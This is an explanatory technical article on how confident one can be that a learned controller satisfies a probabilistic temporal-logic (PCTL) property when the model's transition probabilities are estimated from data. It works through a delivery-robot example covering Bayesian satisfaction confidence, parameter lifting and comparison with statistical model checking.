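# How confident can we be that a learned controller meets a probabilistic temporal-logic property when its model is estimated from data?

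## What is being verified, and why are its probabilities unknown?

Probabilistic model checking uses algorithms to check whether a system that behaves partly at random meets a precise requirement, for example that a robot delivers a parcel without crashing in at least 90% of cases. The field began in the 1980s, mainly with proofs that randomised algorithms work, according to the overview by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), *Probabilistic Model Checking*. Engineers have since applied the method to network protocols, pacemakers, spacecraft and mobile robots. Programs such as PRISM and Storm take a model of the system and a formula in a temporal logic, a language for statements about how events unfold over time, and return a probability or a yes-or-no answer.

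The model must include a probability for every chance event. A learned controller is a program trained to choose actions, such as a neural network that steers a robot or a language model that decides which tool to call next. The probabilities for such a controller and its surroundings are usually estimated from a limited number of observations. The model checker's arithmetic is exact, so its output looks equally precise whether the estimates rest on ten observations or ten million.

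### Models and policies

A Markov chain has a set of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state, and these add up to one. Labels record what is true in a state, such as "goal" or "crash". The next move depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there, which is an assumption that a real system may not satisfy.

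Suppose a delivery robot follows a fixed learned policy to reach a recipient's door. On each attempt, it reaches the door with probability a, crashes with probability b, and otherwise backs off and tries again. We can model this as a Markov chain with three states, "attempt", "goal" and "crash". A retry is a loop from "attempt" back to itself, and "goal" and "crash" are final.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds actions. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a grid of six locations. In one location it can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it gets there with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. The consequences of an action have probabilities, but the choice between the actions has none until somebody supplies a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Fixing the policy "collapses"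 the MDP into a Markov chain, as Gross et al. (2026) put it in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*. If π(α | s) is the probability that the policy picks action α in state s, and P(s, α, s′) the probability that this action leads to s′, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P_π(s, s′) = Σ_α π(α | s) · P(s, α, s′).

When the policy depends only on the current state, the chain has the same states as the MDP. A policy that depends on its whole history needs a chain with infinitely many states, one for each possible history (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). The delivery robot's a and b are sums of this kind, so they already combine what the policy does with how the corridor responds.

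In a parametric model, some probabilities are expressions over unknown parameters, and papers differ in how complex these expressions can be. *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) treats each unknown transition probability as a separate variable. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) allows fractions of polynomials. *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues, 2017), the source of the Bayesian method at the centre of this subject, allows weighted sums of parameters. Two transitions in different parts of the model can therefore share a parameter, and observing either gives evidence about both. The paper assumes that every probability without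 a parameter is known exactly.

### The property

The usual language for the requirement is probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. Only a fragment of it matters here. Writing φ for a formula that is true or false in a state, and ψ for one that is true or false of a path (a sequence of states), the grammar is

φ ::= true | c | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P⋈p [ψ]

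ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ

where c is a label, p a probability and ⋈ one of <, ≤, ≥, >. The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". A path satisfies X φ ("next φ") if φ holds in the state after the first. It satisfies φ₁ U φ₂ ("φ₁ until φ₂") if φ₂ holds somewhere along it and φ₁ holds in every state before that point. Finally, P⋈p [ψ] holds in a state if the paths that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability that meets the bound ⋈ p.

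The robot's requirement is P≥0.9 [¬crash U goal], which means that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches the goal without crashing first. This is called a reach-avoid requirement. The operator U, read as "until", is stricter than the English word because the robot must eventually reach the goal. A robot that stayed in the corridor forever would fail the requirement even though it never crashed.

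Polgreen and colleagues restrict themselves to "until" formulas with no time limit and with no P operator nested inside another. Full PCTL also has a bounded version, U≤k, which requires success within k steps. A controller can satisfy one version and fail the other, as the robot example will show.

### The calculation when every number is known

Suppose for the moment that a and b are known. Let x be the probability that a delivery now in the state "attempt" reaches the goal before a crash. From "goal" the probability is 1 and from "crash" it is 0, so

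x = a · 1 + b · 0 + (1 − a − b) · x,

which gives x = a/(a + b). Adding up the ways to succeed on the first attempt, the second, the third and so on gives the same answer. (If a and b are both zero, the robot retries for ever and x is 0.)

Larger models are checked the same way. The checker first searches the graph of possible moves for states from which success is impossible or certain, then writes one linear equation for each remaining state and solves them together. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* gives an example with a chain of six states. One state loops back to itself with probability 0.1, moves to a dead end with probability 0.1, and otherwise moves to states from which the chain is certain to reach the target. Its probability of success, x, satisfies x = 0.1x + 0.8, so x = 8/9. The starting state leads there with probability 0.9 and to a forbidden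 state with probability 0.1, so its probability of success is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. The property requires a probability *greater* than 0.8, so the starting state fails, but changing one transition probability by a thousandth in the right direction would reverse the result.

The graph search depends only on which moves are possible, so a missing transition can change its result. If the delivery robot had never crashed during testing, a model built from the raw frequencies would have no crash transition, and the checker would report a success probability of exactly 1. Alasmari and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust raw frequencies, because a transition can be possible but too rare to appear in the data.

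Verifying a learned controller adds little to the usual workflow. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the process for Storm, which takes the MDP, the policy and the property and computes the probability that the resulting Markov chain satisfies the property. When some transition probabilities are still symbols, parametric model checking returns a formula in those symbols, here a/(a + b). Deriving the formula can take a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) uses such a formula to incorporate new knowledge about the parameters without running the checker again.

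The formula also defines the feasible set, which is all parameter values for which the property holds. For the robot, a/(a + b) ≥ 0.9 is equivalent to a ≥ 9b, excluding a = b = 0. The robot therefore satisfies the property if it reaches the goal at least nine times as often as it crashes.

### What a hundred attempts establish

The engineers don't know a and b, so they watch 100 attempts and record 48 goals, 2 crashes and 50 retries. The obvious estimates are a = 0.48 and b = 0.02, and the formula gives 0.48/0.50 = 0.96. That exceeds 0.9, so the verdict is "satisfied".

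The estimate of 0.96 doesn't show how confident we can be in it, because 24 goals and 1 crash would give the same figure as 4,800 goals and 200 crashes. Retries cancel out of the ratio, so half of the record has no bearing on this property, and the verdict rests on the 50 attempts that ended in a goal or a crash. Six crashes beside the 48 goals, instead of two, would have lowered the estimate to 0.889 and reversed the verdict. Chance could plausibly explain why there were only two. A robot whose true probability of success is 0.89, and which therefore violates the requirement, would crash at most twice in 50 finished attempts about 8% of the time.

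The property determines which observations count as evidence, and the retries count when it sets a time limit. The estimated probability of reaching the goal within three attempts is 0.96 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.84, so the same robot on the same data fails P≥0.9 [¬crash U≤3 goal].

Calinescu and colleagues observe that engineers can typically get a model's structure right, but that its transition probabilities are much harder to establish. Point estimates carry errors of unknown size, and verification compounds those errors by an unknown amount because the formulas are nonlinear. Alasmari and colleagues give the example of a web server that must handle requests successfully with probability at least 0.92. With too few observations, a 99% confidence interval for that probability might run from 0.76 to 0.98. Because the interval includes 0.92, we cannot tell from the data whether the server meets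 the requirement, yet a point estimate from the same data would have given a yes or a no. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) adds that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. If a controller is tuned to an estimated model, part of its good score may come from errors in the estimate.

The two main fixes are to put a probability distribution over a and b and compute how much of it falls in the feasible set, or to replace each number with a range, which produces an interval MDP.

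### Chance, ignorance and open choice

Even if we knew a and b to ten decimal places, we could not say how tomorrow's delivery will end, because the system itself involves chance. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car that repeatedly accelerates under the same force but does not reach the same velocity each time.

Not knowing whether b is 0.02 or 0.06 is a different kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, which data can reduce. In the same paper's example, we know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, and a better weighing narrows the range. A model with estimated probabilities has both kinds of uncertainty, because the probabilities that describe chance are themselves uncertain. The statement "we are 95% confident that P≥0.9 [¬crash U goal] holds" therefore contains two different kinds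 of probability. The 0.9 refers to the outcomes of deliveries, which would remain uncertain even if we knew the model exactly, while the 95% refers to the state of the evidence. Multiplying them to get an overall chance of success is a mistake, because the robot's true probability of success may well be much higher than 0.9, or a little lower.

The model also contains nondeterminism, meaning choices to which it assigns no probability. For example, a person in the corridor may step aside for the robot or stand in the doorway. Kwiatkowska and Parker list several uses for nondeterminism, including representing unknown environments, the order in which parallel components act, and a controller's options. The field's terminology is inconsistent. Polgreen and colleagues, for example, introduce their unknown parameters as "non-determinism in the form of parameters", although unknown parameters and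 nondeterminism need separate treatment.

An unknown parameter differs from an open choice in having a single value that governs every attempt, so 100 attempts provide evidence about it. An open choice can go differently each time, perhaps in reaction to what the robot does, so seeing a hundred pedestrians step aside puts no limit on what the next one will do. Verification therefore has to cover every way the choice could go. The same pedestrian can be modeled in either form. Giving people in corridors a fixed probability of stepping aside assumes that their habits are stable. Leaving the choice open avoids that assumption but gives a more pessimistic answer.

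### Where the unknown numbers sit

The sum that turns an MDP and a policy into a chain has two factors, and either can be unknown.

In the classic case, the unknown factor is P(s, α, s′), the environment's response. Engineers can compute which action the controller takes in any state, but not what happens next. In the 2021 article with the grid robot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues attribute this kind of randomness to humans, noisy sensors, unreliable communication and faulty hardware. They set the robot's probability of successfully moving east at 0.6 as part of the example. On a real floor, someone would have to estimate that probability by sending the robot east many times and counting the successes.

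Sometimes the controller itself is the unknown. A language-model agent chooses its next step partly at random, based on a long text that no small state can hold, and those who check it often have only records of its runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) builds a Markov chain from such records. It converts each reasoning step, tool call or observation into a vector, groups the vectors into states with labels such as "plan" or "tool result", and counts the transitions between them. *ProbGuard* (2025) also learns a chain from sampled runs, and aims for a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with a chosen confidence level, the chain's probability for a safety property lies within a chosen error of the true one. In both cases the counts mix the agent's behavior with the responses of its surroundings. Calinescu and colleagues could more or less take the structure of their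 software models for granted, but *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives even the states from data, by clustering. The next step may not depend on the current state alone, so the paper requires a test of that assumption before anyone uses the fitted chain.

Finally, another agent may share the scene. Its behaviour hides inside P(s, α, s′), but one can pull it out. If h(c | s) is the probability that a bystander does c in state s, then

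P(s, α, s′) = Σ_c h(c | s) · P(s, α, c, s′),

and h may be the only part nobody knows. Badings and colleagues mention the responses of human operators as a probability that may be no more than an estimate from data. The 2025 overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues describes Markov chains of how people use an app, which researchers inferred from logged activity, and models of diabetes patients' behaviour with insulin pumps, extracted from a clinical dataset.

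How long the data stay useful depends on which part of the system the unknown probabilities describe. The record of 48, 2 and 50 lists outcomes under one policy, so if the engineers retrain the robot, both a and b change and the record is much less useful. If they had also logged the state and action at each step, they could reuse the counts of how the environment responded, at least for the actions the old policy tried. If the robot moved to a building with different people, what the engineers know about wheels and floors would still apply, but what they know about h would not.

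Statistical model checking needs none of these distinctions. It runs the system, or a simulation of it, many times and estimates the probability of a property from the share of runs that satisfy it. The estimate comes with a statistical guarantee on its error, but Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools use unsound methods and are wrong more often than their stated guarantees allow.

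For the delivery robot, this means counting 48 successes in 50 finished deliveries, which gives the same 0.96. The approaches differ once the model has more structure. Polgreen and colleagues point out that statistical model checking needs runs long enough to show whether they satisfy the property, whereas a parametric model can be estimated from any fragment of a run that includes an unknown transition. On a route through ten doors, a run that breaks off after the fourth still contributes four observations of the same parameter, provided the doors really are identical.

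## How do data become a confidence that the property holds?

A parametric model with n unknown probabilities describes a whole family of systems, one for each point θ in an n-dimensional space. The real system is one of these points, and we don't know which. The property holds at some points and fails at the others. The satisfaction confidence, C, is the posterior probability that the real system is at a point where it holds:

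C = P(θ ∈ Θ_φ | D) = ∫_{Θ_φ} p(θ | D) dθ.

Here D stands for the data, Θ_φ for the feasible set of the formula φ, and p(θ | D) for the posterior density.

A model checker computes the feasible set from the model and the formula, and Bayes' rule turns the recorded transitions into a posterior. Integrating the posterior over the feasible set gives C. Engineers can reuse the feasible set when new data arrive, because computing it takes no data. They can also reuse the posterior for a new property, because it doesn't depend on the formula.

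### From linear systems to Markov chains

The use of this integral for Markov models comes from control engineering. Haesaert, Van den Hof and Abate (2015) used it for linear dynamical systems in *Data-driven and Model-based Verification*. In these systems, a vector of continuous quantities changes by a linear rule at each time step, and an instrument measures the output with noise. They proved that for a class of safety properties with a finite time horizon, the feasible set is a polyhedron (a region with flat faces) and is easy to compute.

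In their case study, the output has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5 for five steps, for any input within ±0.2. Under a uniform prior over a large square of parameter values, the confidence C was 0.0165. After 200 noisy measurements of a system that satisfies the property, it rose to 0.779. They then repeated the experiment 100 times for each of several true systems. By their equations, a system with parameters (1, 0) can push the output to about 0.30 at most, and its average confidence was 0.73. With parameters (1, −1), the output can reach 0.48, only just inside the limit, and the average was 0.49. With (1, 1), it can reach 0.57, which violates the property, but the average was still 0.34. Two hundred measurements at that noise level are therefore not enough to determine whether a system near the limit satisfies the property. Confidence also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard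 deviation of about 0.24 for the safest of the three systems.

Polgreen, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2016), in *Data-efficient Bayesian verification of parametric Markov chains*, applied the idea to Markov chains, where the data are counts of transitions. Their 2017 paper extended it to MDPs, keeping the same integral but counting a point as feasible only if the property holds under the worst policy. Molyneux, Wijesuriya and Abate (2020), in *Bayesian Verification of Chemical Reaction Networks*, applied the same three steps to continuous-time Markov chains, using noisy snapshots of molecule counts as data.

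### Finding the feasible set

For the delivery robot, algebra gives the feasible set as a ≥ 9b. The possible pairs (a, b) form a triangle, and the feasible pairs form a thin wedge along one side, covering a tenth of the triangle's area.

Larger models need an algorithm, which usually divides the parameter space into boxes that give each parameter a range, then tries to settle each box as a whole. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced a method for this called parameter lifting. It first gives every state its own copy of the parameters, so that the same parameter may take different values in different states. It then replaces each range with a choice between its two ends, which turns the parametric chain into an ordinary MDP. A standard model checker can compute the worst and best cases for this MDP, and these bound the probability for every point in the box. The whole box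 is feasible if the worst case meets the requirement, and none of it is feasible if the best case fails. Otherwise the algorithm splits the box and tries again.

The separate copies make the bounds loose. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the probability of reaching a target is p(1 − p)q, with p between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 0.175. With separate copies, the opponent can use p = 0.6 in one state and p = 0.3 in the next, which gives 0.294. To prove that the probability stays below 0.2, the algorithm has to split the box and solve at least six models. Heck and colleagues first rewrite the chain to merge steps with the same parameter, after which one model is enough. Some benchmarks with up to 100 parameters, which the older method could not handle, took seconds after this rewriting.

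In the worst case, deciding whether a box contains any feasible point is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a real root. Tools therefore usually leave part of the space undecided. The 2016 method aims to settle at least 95% of it. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026), the user chooses how much of the space may stay undecided, and the algorithm returns the feasible and infeasible parts as unions of disjoint boxes. Most of the work goes into the border between the two. In a manufacturing benchmark from *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026), 68.7% of the space was feasible, 29.1% was infeasible and 2.2% was still undecided when time ran out.

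When part of the parameter space is undecided, we can only bound C. The lower bound is the posterior probability of the boxes known to be feasible, and the upper bound also includes the undecided boxes. These tools measure the undecided part by volume, but a small volume can hold a lot of posterior probability. Suppose a tool cannot decide the region of the robot's parameters where a/(a + b) lies between 0.89 and 0.91. That strip covers 2% of the triangle but holds 8% of the posterior on the engineers' data, so C could be between 0.85 and 0.93. If C matters more than a map of the whole space, it makes sense to split the undecided boxes where the posterior is high.

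### Turning counts into a posterior

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. For the robot's three outcomes, with r for the probability of a retry, its density is proportional to

a^(α₁ − 1) · b^(α₂ − 1) · r^(α₃ − 1).

If all three α are 1, the prior is uniform, so every possible combination of a, b and r is equally likely. The probability of observing 48 goals, 2 crashes and 50 retries is proportional to a⁴⁸ b² r⁵⁰. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives another Dirichlet distribution with the counts added to the α, so the posterior is Dirichlet(49, 3, 51). When a state has only two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution reduces to the Beta distribution, and the same rule applies.

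The posterior mean lies between the prior guess and the observed frequency. Gerasimou and Zhao, in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, write it as a weighted average in which the prior counts as earlier observations. A uniform prior on three outcomes counts as three observations, one of each. With 48 occurrences in 100 observations, the posterior mean of a is therefore 49/103 ≈ 0.476, compared with an observed frequency of 0.48.

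The posterior also allows for events that never occurred in testing. If the robot had finished 50 attempts without a crash, C would be 0.995 rather than 1. This works only if the model includes a crash transition.

In a chain with many states, each state has its own Dirichlet distribution. If no two states share a parameter and the priors are independent, the joint posterior is the product of these distributions, because the transitions observed out of one state give no information about the transition probabilities out of another.

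### The robot's satisfaction confidence

It helps to split the robot's three-way outcome into two questions: whether the attempt ends at all, and if so, whether it ends at the goal. It is a standard fact about the Dirichlet distribution that the answers have independent posteriors. The retry probability r follows Beta(51, 52), and x = a/(a + b), the probability that a finished attempt is a success, follows Beta(49, 3). The property concerns only x, so

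C = P(x ≥ 0.9 | D) = 62,475 · ∫ x⁴⁸ (1 − x)² dx, with x running from 0.9 to 1,

which is about 0.896. Before any data, the uniform prior gave 0.1.

The engineers can also fix the confidence and find the bound that the data support. The 95% lower credible bound on x is about 0.88, so they can state with 95% confidence that the robot succeeds in at least 88% of deliveries, but not that it succeeds in at least 90%.

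| Goals | Crashes | Estimated success probability | Confidence that it is at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 48 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 4,800 | 200 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |
| 48 | 6 | 0.889 | 0.31 |

The first three records have the same point estimate but different satisfaction confidences. In the last row, the confidence that the robot meets the requirement is still almost one in three.

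The same posterior applies with a limit of three attempts. The feasible set is then defined by x(1 − r³) ≥ 0.9, and C falls to about 0.03.

### Drawing parameters instead of integrating

Few models have an integral that can be solved by hand, so in practice we estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. For the robot, we repeatedly draw values of a, b and r from Dirichlet(49, 3, 51), put them into the chain and check the property. The share of draws that pass is an estimate of C. With 10,000 draws, about 8,960 should pass, giving an estimate of about 0.896, and the sampling error in this estimate shrinks as the number of draws grows.

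Polgreen and colleagues test each draw against a feasible set that PRISM computes in advance. One can instead run an ordinary model checker on every drawn chain. This requires one run per draw, but it avoids the undecided regions and works for any property the checker supports.

The result depends on what the engineers test in each draw. If they draw a chain and simulate one delivery in it, the share of successes approaches the posterior mean of x, which is 49/52 = 0.942. This is the probability that the next finished delivery succeeds, averaged over our uncertainty about the robot. If they check the property in each chain instead, the share approaches the probability that the robot meets its requirement, which is 0.896. If the required level were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the first probability would not change, but the second would drop to about 0.47.

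Direct sampling needs a closed-form posterior, which usually doesn't exist when noise hides the states. *Probabilistic verification of partially observable dynamical systems* (Gyori, Paulin and Palaniappan, 2014) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo instead. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new point in the parameter space and accepts or rejects it by comparing the prior and likelihood there with those at the current point, so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It checks the property at every step. The draws are no longer independent, and the user has to discard the early ones.

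### When the integral is a product

Polgreen and colleagues (2017) remark that the integral is equivalent to finding the confidence that each parameter lies in its own feasible set and "taking the product of all the parameter confidence values". This is true if the parameters have independent posteriors and the feasible set is a box, because then the limits on one parameter don't depend on the others, but it isn't true in general.

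Take a robot that has to get through two different doors, with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, and a requirement that it get through both with probability at least 0.5. The feasible set is θ₁θ₂ ≥ 0.5, which has a curved edge. Neither parameter can be below 0.5, so with uniform posteriors each has a confidence of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. The integral is

∫ (1 − 0.5/θ₁) dθ₁, with θ₁ running from 0.5 to 1,

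which equals 0.5 − 0.5 · ln 2 = 0.153. The product is too high because it includes points such as (0.6, 0.6), where each value is possible on its own but the two together fail. Using each parameter's overall range in this way can never give too low a figure, so the error always makes the system look safer than the evidence warrants.

Summing over boxes corrects the shortcut's error, because the product rule is correct within a box and the probabilities of disjoint boxes add. If we cut the range of θ₁ from 0.5 to 1 into five strips and fit the tallest feasible box into each, the probabilities add up to 0.127, which is a lower bound. The smallest boxes that cover the feasible part of each strip give an upper bound of 0.177. With fifty strips, the bounds are 0.151 and 0.156. PRISM already returns its feasible set as boxes, so this method needs no extra tools.

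The remark caused no error in the 2017 experiments, because Polgreen and colleagues set their two parameters equal and the feasible set was a single interval from 0.369 to 0.75. Their sampling method also tests all the parameters in each draw together, so it gives the right answer for a feasible set of any shape.

Independence can fail as well. The robot's a and b are probabilities of different outcomes from the same state, so their sum cannot exceed 1. Treating their separate posteriors, Beta(49, 54) and Beta(3, 100), as independent would give C = 0.904 instead of 0.896. The error is small here, and splitting the outcome into two questions, as above, removes it. The feasible set is also a box in terms of x and r, since x must be at least 0.9 and r can be anything.

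### Pooling counts for a shared parameter

Polgreen and colleagues call states "parameter similar" if their transitions have the same unknown probabilities. They add up the counts from all such states and use the total to update a single prior.

Suppose a route leads through ten identical doors, the robot gets through each with probability θ, and it must get through all ten with probability at least 0.9. That requires θ¹⁰ ≥ 0.9, or θ ≥ 0.9895. The log records 100 attempts at each door, with one failure at each of three doors. Pooling the doors gives 997 successes in 1,000 attempts, and C is 0.993. If the engineers gave each door its own parameter and its own uniform prior, C would be 0.27. Most of the fall comes from the priors. Each uniform prior acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so ten priors add ten imaginary failures, more than the three real ones in the log.

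Pooling therefore assumes that the doors are identical, and the counts only weakly support this. With three failures in 1,000 passages, one door could have a failure probability several times higher than the others without standing out in the data.

### Counts that nobody observed

Simple counting doesn't work when a transition's probability is a weighted sum of parameters. Suppose the robot has to take a lift, which works with a known probability of 0.8, and then the recipient answers the door with an unknown probability θ. The log records only whether the parcel arrived. The parcel arrives with probability 0.8θ and fails to arrive with probability 0.2 + 0.8(1 − θ). If it arrives on 60 of 100 trips, we can't add these counts to a Beta prior for θ, because we don't know how many of the 40 failures were caused by the lift and so carry no information about θ.

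Polgreen and colleagues solve this by adding hidden states to the chain. State splitting inserts a state, here "lift worked", between the start and the outcome. Every transition in the expanded chain then has either a known probability or a single parameter. Transition splitting handles sums such as k₀ + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ by sending each term through its own hidden state, as if we had recorded which of three routes the robot took to the same place. They prove that these two operations reduce any chain with such weighted sums to one with simple parameters. The hidden states make paths longer, which doesn't matter for an "until" formula without a time limit, but a formula that counts steps would have to be checked on the original chain.

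The expanded chain needs counts that the log doesn't contain, so the algorithm samples them. Let N be the number of lift failures among the 40 lost parcels. If we knew N, the posterior of θ would be Beta(61, 41 − N). Averaging over θ under a uniform prior gives each possible N, from 0 to 40, a weight proportional to

C(40, N) · 0.2^N · 0.8^(40 − N) · B(61, 41 − N),

where C(40, N) is the number of ways to choose N failures out of 40 and B is the beta function. The algorithm draws N with these weights, draws θ from the matching Beta distribution, checks whether θ is feasible, and repeats. The resulting values of θ follow the exact posterior, which is a mixture of 41 Beta distributions. With one parameter, ordinary numerical integration would be simpler. The method becomes worthwhile when many parameters appear in overlapping sums.

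The 2017 paper's formula for the hidden shares appears to have a misprint, so it is safer to derive them from the model. For a given θ, the share of failures caused by the lift is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8(1 − θ)). The printed version omits the factor 0.8, which would shift the estimate of θ on these data from 0.75 to about 0.72.

Sampling hidden counts can't recover information missing from the log. If the robot picks one of two entrances at random and the log records only whether it got in, more data will improve the estimate of the average of the two success probabilities but will never show how they differ.

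### The comparison with statistical model checking

In 2016, Polgreen and colleagues compared their method with statistical model checking on a simulated four-state chain. The property required the chain to reach a target state before a forbidden one with probability above 0.5. That probability equals the chain's only parameter, θ, so the property holds exactly when θ is above 0.5. They varied θ from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05.

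Both methods received the same records and started from a uniform prior. The statistical model checker classified each whole run as satisfying or violating the property and discarded runs that did neither. From the remaining runs, it computed a Beta posterior for the probability that a run satisfies the property. The Bayesian method with a model counted every transition whose probability involved θ. Polgreen and colleagues scored both methods by the mean squared difference between the reported confidence and the truth, which is 1 if the property holds and 0 if not. They also used two run lengths, so 1,000 transitions could be 100 runs of 10 steps or 10 runs of 100 steps.

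Their method needed about a tenth of the data that statistical model checking needed for the same accuracy. Above 2,000 transitions, its error was smaller than that of the Monte Carlo integration, a level statistical model checking did not reach even with 200,000 transitions. Dividing the data into long or short runs made almost no difference to their method. For statistical model checking, the error over the whole range of θ was about half as large with long runs as with short ones, although short runs gave the smaller error for θ above 0.55.

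They attribute the advantage of long runs to the large share of short runs that ended before the property was settled. That doesn't fit well with their figures. On average, a run needed 4.33 steps to settle the property at θ = 0.3 and 2.42 steps at θ = 0.7. These lengths match a chain that leaves its first state with probability θ at each step and settles the property one step later. In such a chain, only about 4% of ten-step runs would end undecided at θ = 0.3. Long runs also give a tenth as many verdicts for the same number of transitions, so one would expect them to do worse throughout.

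A simpler explanation for the overall advantage is that Polgreen and colleagues' method gets more information from each run. In their talk slides, they describe the unit of information as one run for statistical model checking and one transition with a parameter for their method. A ten-step run contains several such transitions but gives only one verdict on the property.

### How much of the gain comes from the model

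Both methods were Bayesian and started from the same kind of prior, but only one used knowledge of the chain, so the tenfold saving comes largely from that knowledge.

Knowing the structure doesn't always help. For the delivery robot, the two methods use the same 50 finished attempts and give the same answer. For the route with ten doors, suppose the record came from 100 complete routes, with a person helping the robot through whenever it failed. Statistical model checking would count 97 successes and 3 failures and give a confidence of 0.993, the same as from the pooled counts. An engineer who knew the layout but could not assume the doors were identical would get 0.27, a lower confidence than an engineer with no model would get.

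The model helps when the runs are incomplete. Suppose the same 1,000 passages came from 250 fragments of four doors each. No fragment covers the whole route, so none can end in success, but three end in failure. A statistical model checker that discards undecided runs would keep only those three and report a confidence near zero, while the pooled counts still give 0.993. In the 2016 chain, successes and failures took equally long, so discarding undecided runs wasted some data but did not bias the result.

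Research on statistical model checking supports the same conclusion. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) improves methods that estimate each transition of an unknown MDP, reducing the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude. The savings come partly from sharper statistical bounds and partly from knowing which transitions exist and which matter for the property. A setting where the graph is known but the probabilities are not is called "grey box". *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) also reports a "huge impact" from knowing how many successors each action has, but notes that this assumes more about the model. If the assumed structure is wrong, C can be high for a system that fails, an error that a black-box count of complete runs would not share.

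### Near the edge of the feasible set

In the 2016 experiment, neither method did well at θ = 0.5, the edge of the feasible set. Polgreen and colleagues explain that the posterior there should peak at the edge, with half its area on each side, so C should be 0.5.

That is right on average, but individual results vary widely. With plenty of data, the posterior is a narrow peak whose centre is off from the true value by about the peak's width, in a random direction. If the true value is exactly on the edge, the confidence C is therefore almost equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so about one record in twenty would give a C above 0.95.

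More data don't solve this problem. With no data and half the parameter space feasible, C is always 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.25. With a lot of data from a system on the edge of the feasible set, the error approaches 1/3. The 2017 experiments show a similar effect just inside the edge. The feasible set began at 0.369, and at a true value of 0.4 the error was larger with runs of ten steps than with runs of two. Polgreen and colleagues note that once the posterior is narrow, a small shift in its peak moves much of its probability mass into or out of the feasible set.

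If the true success rate is not right at the required threshold, enough data will settle whether the property holds, but the amount needed rises steeply as the margin between the two shrinks. Suppose the delivery robot's record always matches its true success rate exactly. If that rate is 0.96, about 75 finished attempts give 0.95 confidence that it is at least 0.9. At a true rate of 0.92, the same confidence takes a little over 600 attempts, and at 0.91 about 2,500. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of attempts, so a controller tuned to just meet its requirement needs the most data to verify.

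## How is the environment's free choice kept apart from unknown probabilities?

So far the delivery robot's model has been a Markov chain, which has no open choices. The people around the robot introduce such choices. Polgreen and colleagues handle these choices and the unknown parameters in separate steps, so they don't have to assign probabilities to the choices.

### Policies first, parameters second

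Fix a parameter value θ. The parametric MDP is now an ordinary MDP, and a model checker can compute the lowest probability of success under any policy. ("Policy" here means any rule that settles the open choices, whoever makes them.) For a requirement of the form "at least p", Polgreen and colleagues count θ as feasible if even this lowest probability is high enough:

θ ∈ Θ_φ exactly when min_σ P_θ^σ(ψ) ≥ p.

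Here σ ranges over the policies, and P_θ^σ(ψ) is the probability of ψ in the Markov chain that σ and θ produce together. The result is a set of parameter values that doesn't depend on any particular policy. Its posterior probability is the satisfaction confidence C, as it is for a Markov chain, and defining C this way doesn't require assigning probabilities to policies.

The computation follows the same order. Parameter lifting turns a parametric chain into an MDP. Storm also uses lifting to turn a parametric MDP into a two-player game, in which one player makes the open choices and the other picks an end of each parameter range.

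The worst policy can differ from one parameter value to the next. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, point out that the worst-case probability therefore usually follows different formulas in different regions of the parameter space, which get hard to write down as parameters are added. They keep the same separation, finding the worst policy at each sampled parameter value and then measuring how much of a parameter distribution lies where the requirement fails. This distribution describes the conditions a tester wants to cover and is uniform in the experiments, so the result is not a posterior confidence. They also check several requirements at once, each against its own worst policy, so a parameter value can violate two requirements even if no single policy violates both.

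### Two kinds of traffic

Suppose the robot's 100 recorded attempts all took place in heavy traffic. The engineers then test the same learned policy in light traffic and record 30 goals, no crashes and some retries. They don't want to guess how often each kind of traffic will occur, so they give the model's state "attempt" two actions, "heavy" and "light", each with its own probabilities of reaching the goal and crashing.

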